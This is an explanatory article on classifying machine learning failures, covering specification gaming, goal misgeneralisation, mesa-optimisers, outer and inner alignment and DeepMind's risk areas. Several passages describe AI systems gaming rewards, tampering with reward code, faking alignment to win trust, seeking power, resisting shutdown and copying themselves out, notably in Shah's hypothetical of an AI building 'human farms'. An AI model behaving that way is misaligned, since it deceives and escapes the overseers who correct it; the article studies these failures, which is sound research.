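# Taxonomies of machine learning failures and the framings they rest on

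## What a failure classification is for, and the terms it uses

A taxonomy of machine learning failures is a scheme for sorting the ways in which trained systems go wrong. Machine learning makes software by fitting a model to data, whereas in ordinary programming people write the rules, and its failures vary widely. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, describe a model that diagnosed pneumonia from chest X-rays well at one hospital but significantly worse at two other hospital networks. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, recounts how a New York attorney filed a brief in 2023 that cited six nonexistent court cases generated by ChatGPT. Many schemes exist for classifying such failures. A prominent one in AI safety research separates outer misalignment (roughly, a wrong training objective) from inner misalignment (roughly, a system that learned to pursue something other than the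 objective). Others sort failures by attacker, component or stage of development.

People build these schemes for practical reasons. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, wanted to give software developers, security staff, lawyers and policymakers a common vocabulary, and they report that Microsoft changed its software development process because of theirs. People who keep incident records need categories so that they can count similar incidents together. Bajaj wants to use the label to route each problem to the team that owns the broken part, instead of sending everything to the people who train the model.

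### Failure, fault, cause and harm

Much of the vocabulary comes from dependable computing, the branch of engineering that deals with systems people have to rely on. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. A fault can stay dormant for years until some input activates it, and many errors never cause a failure.

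In an invented example, a clothing shop takes back full-price goods within thirty days and sale goods within fourteen. A customer who bought a coat in the sale asks the shop's support chatbot how long she has to return it, and the chatbot answers "thirty days". She brings the coat back on day twenty, and the shop refuses to refund the €120 she paid.

The failure is the wrong answer. The fault is the defect behind it, which might lie in data, code, design or the system's surroundings. People would ordinarily call the fault a cause too, but it helps to keep "cause" for whatever introduced the fault, such as a contractor in a hurry or an updating job that nobody was responsible for. The harm is the €120. If the customer returns the coat on day ten, the failure and the fault are unchanged but there is no harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) distinguishes these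 cases in *Name it to tame it*, where an AI incident is an event that leads to harm and an AI hazard is one that could plausibly do so.

Software can also cause harm when it has no fault. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that safety engineering must address the harm a system does while meeting its specification, and objects to AI developers who treat "the system does what we intended" as a safety claim. A minor example would be a chatbot that correctly recites an unfair refund rule.

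These terms are less settled than the coat example suggests. Khlaaf points out that "fault", "error" and "failure" have no consistent meaning across standards. The definitions in that paper come from an international software standard in which an error can be a human mistake and a fault is the resulting defect in the software, so the error comes before the fault. Avižienis and colleagues put the fault before the error. What counts as a failure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system, because the failure of a component is a fault in the larger system that contains it. If the shop's search tool returns the wrong page, that is a failure for the search team and a fault for the chatbot team. People can also disagree about whether a failure occurred. Avižienis and colleagues judge a service by the function the system is meant to perform, and a written specification can misdescribe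 that function, so deciding whether anything failed may take judgment after the event.

Classifications differ partly because they sort different links of this chain. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019), one of several published lists of engineering defects, sorts faults and stresses that the training data or settings can be at fault even when the code has no bugs. Saria and Subbaswamy sort sources of failure in supervised learning, including inadequate data and poor documentation. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) start from 9,705 incident entries and classify what people did afterwards. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) see the main divide as between schemes that record why an incident happened and schemes that record what harm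 it did. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents, hosts several schemes of both kinds, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. For the coat, "bad training data", "financial loss" and "company apologised" could all be correct labels, because they describe different links of the chain.

### Three training loops

Some categories only make sense for models trained in a particular way. Most of what follows involves three training procedures. In all three, the model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer changes a little at a time.

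Supervised learning starts from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. The computer takes an input x with its label y, runs x through the model and gets a probability for each possible answer. A loss function then turns the result into a measure of error. A common choice is

L = −ln p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability the model gave to the labelled answer. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3, so confident mistakes are expensive. Next the computer works out, for every parameter, which direction of change would reduce the loss, moves each one slightly that way, and goes on to the next examples.

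Self-supervised prediction uses the same arithmetic without the labellers. The model reads a passage of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The loss for the passage is the sum of −ln p(actual next token | earlier tokens) over all positions, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Developers of large language models begin this way because text is more plentiful than labels. Whatever the text contains counts as correct, so a web page with last year's refund rule is as good a target as one with this year's.

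Reinforcement learning has no answer key. The model receives an observation and chooses an action; the rule by which it chooses is its policy. The action has some effect, and a reward function gives the behaviour a score. After many attempts the computer adjusts the parameters so that actions which tended to precede high scores become more likely. In symbols, training tries to raise

J = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

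the expected total of the rewards r, with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With a chatbot the action is usually a word or a whole reply, and the reward often comes from a second model that developers have trained to predict which replies people prefer.

| | Supervised learning | Self-supervised prediction | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Low loss on labelled examples | Low loss on the next word | High expected total reward |
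| Feedback | The answer a labeller supplied | The word that came next in the text | A score, with no correct answer attached |
| Learned behaviour | A mapping from inputs to answers | Probabilities for how a text continues | A policy for choosing actions |

The feedback row matters most for classifying failures. A score of two out of five doesn't show what a five would have looked like, so the model has to find better replies by trial and error. It also generates its own training data, since only the replies it tries get scored. In the usual forms of the other two procedures, the data are fixed in advance, and a bad guess doesn't change the next example.

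Commercial chatbots have commonly gone through all three, starting with prediction on a huge body of text, followed by supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers) and then reinforcement learning.

### One wrong refund rule, three faults

In the invented shop, the same two words, "thirty days", could come from quite different places.

Suppose the shop fine-tuned its chatbot on 5,000 old customer questions, each paired with an approved answer, and a contractor pasted the answer for full-price goods onto 400 questions about sale goods. Training then worked as it should. It lowered the loss, which on those 400 examples meant teaching the chatbot to answer "thirty days".

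Or suppose the examples were fine, and the shop then trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning, using the star rating that customers leave at the end of a chat as the reward. Customers who are told "thirty days" give higher ratings than those who are told "fourteen", and they rate the chat before they have tried to return anything, so the chatbot gradually learns to give the more generous answer.

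Or suppose nothing was wrong with the training. When a question comes in, a search component fetches a page from the shop's help site and adds it to the model's input. The shop shortened the return period for sale goods in March, but the search index still holds the February version of the page, so the model repeats the old return period.

Only the version with the star ratings has a reward in its explanation. The chatbot in the other two may have gone through reinforcement learning earlier, but that reward has nothing to do with the coat. In the version with the mislabelled examples, the error is in the label. Flipping the sign of the loss and calling it a reward wouldn't change that, because the number would still measure agreement with the label. The version with the outdated page doesn't involve a training signal at all.

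When a system trained with a reward fails, the reward is not necessarily at fault. Bajaj describes a bug in TRL, a widely used open-source library for reinforcement learning on language models, that could have occurred even with a perfect reward function. One line of code replaced a correction factor that should have been separate for each token with an average over the whole sequence. The training loss went down and the policy seemed to improve, but the parameter updates were wrong throughout. A contributor discovered the bug by comparing the code with another developer's published specification.

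A transcript of the conversation about the coat would look the same in all three versions. To tell them apart, an engineer has to read the log of fetched pages, give the model the current page and ask again, search the fine-tuning examples for sale goods, and compare the model's answers from before and after reinforcement learning. A journalist or regulator who has only the transcript can't do any of these things.

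### Four tests for a classification

In *A compendium and evaluation of taxonomy quality attributes*, Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen (2023) reviewed 324 publications to find out how to tell a good taxonomy from a bad one. Of 270 software engineering papers in the review, only 56 considered any quality attribute. The review ends with seven attributes, three of which apply directly to machine learning failures. A fourth test, whether a category helps identify a repair, comes from engineers who maintain machine learning systems.

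**Coverage** is measured by trying to classify a collection of cases and counting those that fit no category. A scheme with categories only for training defects has no place for the shop's outdated page. The count is easy to manipulate, since adding an "other" category brings it to zero, and it is more informative when the cases were not used to build the scheme. Coverage also declines over time. Sidhu and colleagues remark that a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the network design behind current language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

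**Exclusiveness** means that no case should fall under two categories of the same dimension. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) enforces this by giving each of 1,331 reported incidents involving children a single primary failure mode, the most immediate contributor. The counts therefore add up to the total, but they leave out other contributing factors. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) instead treats system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors as complementary views of one incident. A compromise is to use several dimensions with exclusive categories within each. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, which would allow 256 combinations if all were possible, and they identify 31 as likely.

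**Agreement.** Different people, given the same cases, should assign them alike. Raw agreement flatters a scheme with one very common category, because two people who mostly tick that box will often match by luck. A standard correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of matching labels and pₑ the share expected by chance. Say two raters match on 80 of 100 cases, and each puts 70 of them under "training" and 30 under "other". Chance alone would give 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, so κ is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which is a good deal less impressive than 80%. The test costs real work, and Unterkalmsteiner and Abdeen left it out of their own comparison of six taxonomies for that reason. A low score is also ambiguous. The categories may be vague, or the records may be too thin for anyone to apply them, as with the transcript about the coat.

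A failure category should tell someone what to fix. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026), a study of the software that passes requests between applications and language models, describes two failures that produce the same "too many requests" message. In one, many programs retry at the same instant after a brief outage, and the fix is to add random delays. In the other, a counter on the server never goes back down after a failed request, and the fix is to correct the clean-up code. Sorting by symptom would put both failures in one category, which would not show which fix is needed.

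This test separates the three versions of the refund answer because each needs a different repair. The first needs corrected training labels and retraining, the second needs a new reward and retraining, and the third needs only a refreshed search index, which takes an afternoon. But *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) distinguishes the failure labels researchers choose from the interventions available to engineers, and observes that one intervention typically serves several labels. In a real case, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, which the airline's policy did not allow, and a tribunal found the airline liable. Bajaj attributes the failure to the lack of any component that checked the chatbot's claims against a live policy database. The same check in the invented shop would stop "thirty days" from reaching the customer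 in all three versions, but it would not fix the bad training labels, the star-rating reward or February's page.

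## Wrong objective or wrong learned goal

The shop trained its chatbot on star ratings, which rewarded pleasing answers over correct ones. A system can also go wrong when its reward is exactly right, because several behaviours may earn the same reward in training when the designers intended only one of them. Much of the vocabulary of AI safety depends on this distinction. Two video-game experiments show it more clearly than most commercial failures do, because a game's scoring rule is simple enough for anyone to check.

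### The boat that circles for points

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

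The agent found a secluded lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It circled there repeatedly, timing each loop to reach the targets just as they came back. It caught fire, rammed other boats and travelled the wrong way around the course, but it scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than anyone can score by completing the course normally.

Training raised the score as intended, but the score was a poor proxy for winning the race. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, and compare it to a student who copies someone else's homework to get a good mark. OpenAI's suggested remedies all replace or supplement the score with demonstrations by human players, human judgments of how the boat is doing, or a reward inferred from many similar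 games. The inferred reward could be faulty too. An agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might learn that leaving the road never matters much.

### The agent that runs past the coin

CoinRun is a simple platform game for testing how well agents handle levels they have not seen. In the original version, from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a character starts on the far left, a single coin lies on the far right, and obstacles in between kill the character on contact. Only the coin earns a reward. A level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates the levels, so there are far too many to memorise.

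In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels like these, giving 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. They then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still handled the enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations after training with correct feedback.

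The agent received its reward, R, only for touching the coin. But the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so a reward R′ for reaching that end would have given the same points on every completed level. The training data could not distinguish the two, so the choice between them depended on inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. "Move right" appears to be easier to learn than "move to the coin".

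An agent that runs to the end might have learned to go right, or it might have learned to head for the wall that stood next to the coin in training. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. Their training method also produces a critic, a second component that guides the policy's learning by estimating how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The policy had therefore learned to go right, while the critic had learned something closer to "be at the wall", which is a reason for caution about attributing a single goal to the system.

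Counting collected coins can mislead as well, because an agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for the baseline agent. The standard agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it, even though the reward was unchanged. Unlike the boat, which needed a different score, the coin runner needed more varied levels. Such a small change is not always enough, however. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agents learned to go to that corner, and they kept using location as a guide until the researchers spread the cheese over quite a large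 region.

The unintended goal need not match the reward perfectly in training, either. In another of their games, agents earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests two to one, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, even though half the keys were useless.

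Language models can show the same pattern. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was at position A. The reward for answering A was correct for that training set, but the model learned to choose by position. The paper presents this as goal misgeneralisation and a counterpart of CoinRun, although its title includes "reward hacking".

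### Base objectives and learned optimisers

People often class the boat as outer misalignment and the coin runner as inner misalignment. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the terms, defined inner misalignment much more narrowly. It starts by defining an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

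Every training algorithm is an optimiser in this sense, since it searches through settings of a model's parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call the algorithm the base optimiser, and the criterion it uses to compare models the base objective. In reinforcement learning, the base objective is generally the expected total reward. The trained model may sometimes be an optimiser too. For example, a network might predict the results of several plans and pick the one whose result scores best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimiser (they offer *mesa* as the Greek opposite of *meta*) and its criterion the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good performance in training.

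The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between what the programmers intend and the base objective, while the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective.

The paper's toy example is a maze in which every door is red during training. The base objective is

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise,

but an agent would have done equally well in training with

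O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise.

If the doors are now blue and red objects are scattered around, an agent that plans its route by O_alt will navigate skilfully to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call this agent pseudo-aligned because its objective agreed with the base objective on past data but doesn't agree with it everywhere.

On this definition, a model that is not an optimiser cannot be inner misaligned, because it has no mesa-objective. This excludes many models, including image classifiers, which the paper gives as an example of networks that training has optimised but that do not, in general, optimise anything themselves. An observer cannot tell whether a system is an optimiser from its behaviour alone, because that depends on its internal algorithm. The paper uses a separate term, "behavioural objective", for what a system appears to aim at,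 and the term applies even to a brick, which has the trivial objective of behaving like a brick.

The CoinRun experiments therefore establish a behavioural objective at most. The network might plan a route to the right-hand end, or it might have learned reflexes such as "go right, and jump if something is in the way". Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate learned optimisation. The best-known example of inner misalignment may therefore not be inner misalignment in the original sense.

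How much the restriction matters depends on whether a system needs internal search to pursue a goal coherently. Hubinger and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume that search is enough for coherent goals, and they do so, but they say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. They also point out that, under the restriction, preventing learned optimisers from arising would avoid the inner problem altogether.

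Jan Leike, in *What is inner alignment?*, gives a version closer to ordinary machine learning. He considers a policy that faces a new task each time and must infer from its observations which outcomes are good, because it receives no rewards after training. In his simplest case the true reward is r = f(o), where o is what the policy observes and f is a fixed function. The policy can do well only if it has learned an approximation of f. If o later falls outside the range seen in training, the approximation may be badly off, and the policy will then pursue the wrong outcomes. Leike thinks this problem reduces to others that developers have to solve anyway. Given a trustworthy reward for the new situations, they can detect the change and retrain the policy, although in high-stakes settings they must also prevent unsafe actions in the meantime.

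### A later definition and a simpler one

The 2019 wording left open when exactly an objective matches an intention. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, supplied a test. Write M*(r) for the set of models that perform optimally on an objective r, given perfect training and unlimited data. Then

r is outer aligned if every model in M*(r) is intent aligned.

A model is intent aligned if pursuing its behavioural objective perfectly would not lead to actions that people would judge bad or dangerous. "Perfect training and unlimited data" means that the model gives the best possible output on every input it meets, including inputs after release. This idealisation removes the effects of any particular training run, so the verdict depends only on the objective.

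The CoastRunners score fails the test because circling earns more points than racing, and better training would not change that. The CoinRun reward passes, at least if coins are all anyone wants, because an optimal player picks up the coin wherever it lies. Hubinger's example of a failure is training a model to maximise the number of paperclips, an objective that unlimited data would not improve. In the discussion below the post, he concedes that the concept starts to break down where a reward function has no clear meaning outside its training environment, which is one of several difficulties with the distinction.

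The post still reserves "inner alignment" for learned optimisers, but it adds a broader property, objective robustness, for any model whose behavioural objective agrees with the base objective. The coin runner lacks objective robustness, whatever is going on inside its network. The pieces fit together as follows:

- inner alignment → objective robustness
- outer alignment and objective robustness → intent alignment
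- intent alignment and capability robustness → alignment

Capability robustness means the system still performs well on its own behavioural objective in new situations. The implications between these properties hold in one direction only. A model with no internal optimiser can be objective robust without being inner aligned. Outer and inner alignment together do not guarantee good behaviour, because a system can have the right goal and still be too incompetent to avoid doing damage.

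Another version avoids the question of what is inside the model. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes the task a designer wants done, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system actually does. The usual names for these are the ideal, design and revealed specifications, or objectives. For a language model, the ideal objective might be to respond sensibly to any prompt and the design objective to predict the next word, which CSET calls a powerful but far from perfect proxy.

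For the star-rated chatbot, the ideal objective was to give correct information about returns, the design objective was to get a high rating, and the revealed objective, judging by its answers, was to tell customers what they liked to hear. The problem here is the mismatch between the ideal and design objectives, while in CoinRun it is the mismatch between the design and revealed objectives.

Anyone can apply the three levels without inspecting the network's internals, and they work as well for a classifier as for a game-playing agent. This also makes the second gap very broad. If a robot trained to walk falls over on ice, its behaviour doesn't match its design objective, but nobody would say it had learned the goal of falling over.

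### Incompetence and wrong goals

In *2-D Robustness*, a short note that grew out of the work on learned optimisation, Mikulik (2019) distinguishes two ways a system can fail under distribution shift, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use. The system may break in a new situation, or it may remain competent and achieve something other than the base objective. Mikulik therefore proposes measuring robustness on two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment, instead of the usual single scale of how far performance drops.

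More robustness is always better on the single scale but not on the two axes, because a system that competently pursues a wrong objective can be worse than a confused one. A sufficiently capable system with a wrong objective might, for instance, hinder attempts to shut it down. Mikulik admits that there is no obvious way to measure the two axes, unlike the single scale.

An experiment in Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produces both failures from one agent. The agent moved around a simulated three-dimensional world and earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which changed from one episode to the next. In training it had the company of an expert bot that visited the spheres correctly, and it learned to follow the bot. The researchers then altered the test in two ways:

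- They flipped the agent's view upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent.
- They replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent navigated the obstacles as deftly as before and followed the bot from one penalty to the next, even though its observations included the rewards it was losing.

An agent that stands still or moves at random in this world usually scores a total of 0 or 1. The agent that followed the anti-expert scored well below zero, so its skill made the result worse.

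Shah, Varma and colleagues use the contrast to define goal misgeneralisation. It occurs when, in the test situation, a model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. A model counts as capable of a task if making it good at the task would take little tuning compared with learning the task from scratch. They call this account of capability provisional. The definition doesn't require the model to contain an explicit goal or perform any search.

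It also doesn't require reinforcement learning. The same paper describes a test of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The researchers gave it ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the two unknown values. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. Given an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it tended to ask a needless question first, like "What's 6?". It could do the arithmetic, and its behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

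Deciding whether behaviour "fits some other goal" takes judgment, and Langosco and colleagues try to replace the judgment with a calculation. Let τ be the path an agent takes. They compute p_agt(τ), the probability of that path if something with a goal produced it, averaged over possible goals, and p_dev(τ), its probability if a rule without a goal produced it, averaged over possible rules. A policy's failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its paths,

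p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

They tried this on a small grid. The method gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that reliably walked to where the goal used to be, and 0.0674 to one that had memorised one route and behaved randomly elsewhere. So the method works where a computer can list all the possible goals. In anything much larger, the calculation quickly becomes intractable, and it is hard to define useful starting probabilities for all the possible goals. For CoinRun, they relied on watching the agent and on follow-up tests such as the permeable wall.

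Specification gaming is easier to tell from goal misgeneralisation, at least in games. Langosco and colleagues note that a system that exploits a bad reward scores highly on that reward, while a system with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on its training reward.

| System | Reward when it fails | Competence when it fails | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | High | Kept | Specification gaming |
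| CoinRun agent, coin moved | Low | Kept | Goal misgeneralisation |
| Sphere agent, view flipped | Low | Lost | Capability failure |

Once a product is in use, there may be no reward to look up, so someone has to fill in the second column using their own judgment of what the reward would have been.

### DeepMind's two classifications

In 2022 members of DeepMind's safety team reviewed published threat models, meaning accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. They classified each one by its technical cause, which could be specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation or both, and by its path to disaster. The path was either a single misaligned system seeking power or complicated interactions between many systems that people depend on and can't easily switch off.

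To sort failures by cause, the team needed a rule for when feedback is bad. It called training feedback good if it rewards exactly those outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. A failure counts as specification gaming if the feedback on the actual training data was bad. It counts as goal misgeneralisation if the AI competently pursues an unintended goal on inputs from outside the training data. The team acknowledged the awkward consequence that one wrongly scored example among a huge number is enough to classify a failure as specification gaming, even if that example made no difference to what the model learned.

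Five of the threat models substantially involved both causes and led to power-seeking, and the team put its own consensus scenario in the same group. It saw this as a sign that researchers agreed more than their arguments suggested. But with so many scenarios in one group, the division by cause did little to separate them. The team also noted that the five would still work with one of the causes removed. The classification was more useful for identifying a gap in the literature reviewed, where the team found no scenario in which goal misgeneralisation led to disaster through the interaction of many systems.

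Three years later the pair had become a subdivision of something larger. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They distinguish four areas of risk:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
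- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and fixing any one of them would not have prevented it.

The paper defines the areas by the countermeasures they need. A hostile user calls for restricted access, a hostile model for better training and monitoring, and an honest mistake for ordinary safety engineering such as testing. The paper states that this is not a categorisation, because the areas overlap and don't cover everything. For example, a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company would belong to two areas.

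The word "knowingly" is important here, and the paper uses it very broadly. A harmful output counts as misaligned if it has intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse, and a reason is intrinsic if it is present somewhere in the system or its training process. Extrinsic reasons lie in surroundings that the system had no information about. For example, if an assistant jokes about death to someone who, unknown to it, is at a funeral, the output counts as a mistake rather than as misaligned.

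By this standard, the shop's chatbot would be misaligned if it answered "thirty days" because of the 400 mislabelled answers, since the defect is in its training data. The same answer would probably be a mistake if it came from the out-of-date help page. This classification matches the difference in repairs. But few people would say that a chatbot repeating a contractor's copying error is knowingly causing harm.

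Shah, Irpan and colleagues name two possible sources of misalignment, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. Flawed training data now counts as a flawed specification, as does a flawed reward. The two sources can also combine. In an experiment the paper cites, language models that learned minor specification gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally went on to tamper with the code that computed their reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) names the same two sources, calling them goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation, and also allows that both can occur at once.

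Shah, Irpan and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't share and deliberately disempowers people to achieve it. They think this would require specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and greater capability together. They say specification gaming is very common, and they expect models to become able to plan as they improve. They are least sure whether goal misgeneralisation would produce long-term goals. They had not yet seen this happen, and their estimates of its likelihood range from very unlikely to plausible.

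## Why one failure can fit both categories

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper allows that one failure can come from both specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. People can also agree on every fact about a failure and still disagree about which of the two it was. Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, saw this when he gave a two-part quiz to ten or more full-time alignment researchers. He published the results in January 2023.

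The AI in the quiz writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Programmers tell it what they want, and if they judge the result useful, they merge it and the AI gets a reward. During training their judgement is always correct. After release, the AI builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements.

The second scenario adds that the AI had noticed it was being trained and wrote useful code only to win the programmers' trust. It was already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

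Most of the researchers thought the first scenario was outer misalignment, and almost all of them thought the second was inner. Those answers are inconsistent, because the second scenario is the first with more detail. If the second is clearly inner, the first has to be either inner or undecided.

The answers would make sense if "outer" meant "probably outer", and one reader of Shah's post said they had thought roughly that. Shah doubts that this explains the group's answers, because he would expect most researchers to find the second story fairly likely once they had heard the first. He suspects that people respond to the wording. A description of the training process sounds like outer misalignment, and a description of the model's plans sounds like inner misalignment, although most catastrophes of this kind would involve both. He is less sure that the researchers would be confused if they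 had time to think, because they changed their minds quickly once they discussed the quiz. But *Outer Alignment*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, warns that even experienced researchers are often unable to tell the two apart.

### By objective, by generalisation, by cause

The most familiar definition calls a failure outer if the training objective rewards it and inner if it doesn't. To apply this to the farms, we have to specify the training objective. If it was the usefulness of the code as a programmer would judge it, the farms score badly and the failure is inner. If it was the chance that a programmer clicks "merge", the farms score very well and the failure is outer. The rewards in training were the same on either reading, because nobody was forced to click "merge" during training.

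The two readings differ only about the reward people "would have" given in a situation that never arose. In CoinRun, code computes the points, so anyone can run it on a level where the coin has moved. It is less obvious what a programmer would have approved of, because that depends on whether one imagines the programmer judging freely or as a prisoner on the farm. Shah objects that the label depends on which of these one imagines.

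A reader raised another objection, which Shah accepted. The model learned only from the rewards it actually received, so the hypothetical reward had no effect on it, even if everyone knew what that reward would have been. This makes it odd to classify the model's failure by the hypothetical reward.

Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) starts with much the same test and explains where it fails. The test works when the new setting resembles the old one, as when a program trained to play Go against an AI plays a human. Ngo worries most about policies that stay competent in settings very unlike their training, where there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward. He also thinks neither label quite fits reward tampering, in which a policy gets a high reward by interfering with whatever delivers it. He allows that manipulating human supervisors could count as tampering too.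 If so, the farms might belong in a separate category.

Shah's second definition is based only on the feedback given in training, much like the rule DeepMind's team used to sort threat models in 2022. A failure is outer if the feedback was bad and inner if the system generalised badly from good feedback. An advantage is that each label suggests a repair: correcting the feedback for outer failures and varying the training data for inner ones. Under the objective-based definition, a failure can count as outer because the reward would have been wrong on inputs that never came up in training, even though correcting the reward on those inputs would produce the same system.

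But this definition depends on what counts as good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding useful code and not rewarding useless code, both scenarios are inner failures. If it also means rewarding useful code only when the AI wrote it for the right reasons, the second scenario becomes an outer failure, because the programmers rewarded code that the AI wrote to deceive them.

| Definition | Extra choice | First scenario | Second scenario |
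|---|---|---|---|
| By objective | The objective was useful code, as a programmer would judge it | Inner | Inner |
| By objective | The objective was a click on "merge" | Outer | Outer |
| By generalisation | Good feedback rewards good outputs | Inner | Inner |
| By generalisation | Good feedback rewards good outputs with good reasons | Undecided | Outer |

No row gives the majority's answers, which were outer for the first scenario and inner for the second.

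The generalisation-based definition also needs a boundary between training and use. One commenter asked about a superintelligence that causes a catastrophe during training, with good feedback and no distribution shift. Shah replied that one could count everything before the system begins to carry out its plan as training and everything after as the test, but this requires someone to know when the system began.

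Both definitions have trouble with mixed cases, such as when the feedback was slightly wrong and the system also generalised badly. Ngo suggests asking whether incorrect rewards or inductive bias was the main cause. Both contribute to everything a policy does, so he proposes estimating how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. The failure is outer if correcting a few training examples would have been enough, and inner if the bias was so strong that changing the rewards would hardly have helped. CoinRun is inner by this test, because no change to the rewards can teach an agent to prefer the coin to the end of the level as long as the coin is always there. Langosco and colleagues had to move some coins instead.

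Under this test, a failure's category can change as reward methods improve. Developers currently reward a policy for what it does, but there are speculative proposals to base rewards on its internal activity as well. If these worked, many failures that now count as inner would become outer, because a better reward could have prevented them. Ngo considers this a strength, since turning an inner failure into a more legible outer one is a step towards fixing it. It would also complicate incident records, because two identical failures could get different labels depending on what developers knew how to reward at the time. Shah thinks the causal version improves on the other two as a way of thinking, but finds it hard to make precise because many failures don't have a single root cause.

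Ngo's preferred framing concerns the goals inside a network. He defines a goal as an internal representation of some feature of outcomes that correlates strongly with the policy's estimates of how good those outcomes are. There is some evidence that networks represent outcomes, such as the neurons DeepMind found in a policy for the video game Quake III that coded for events like a teammate holding a flag. On this framing, a policy is misaligned if the things it values for their own sake correlate poorly with human preferences, and a policy with no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. But to decide whether a bad goal is an outer or an inner failure, Ngo goes back to asking whether different training rewards could have prevented it.

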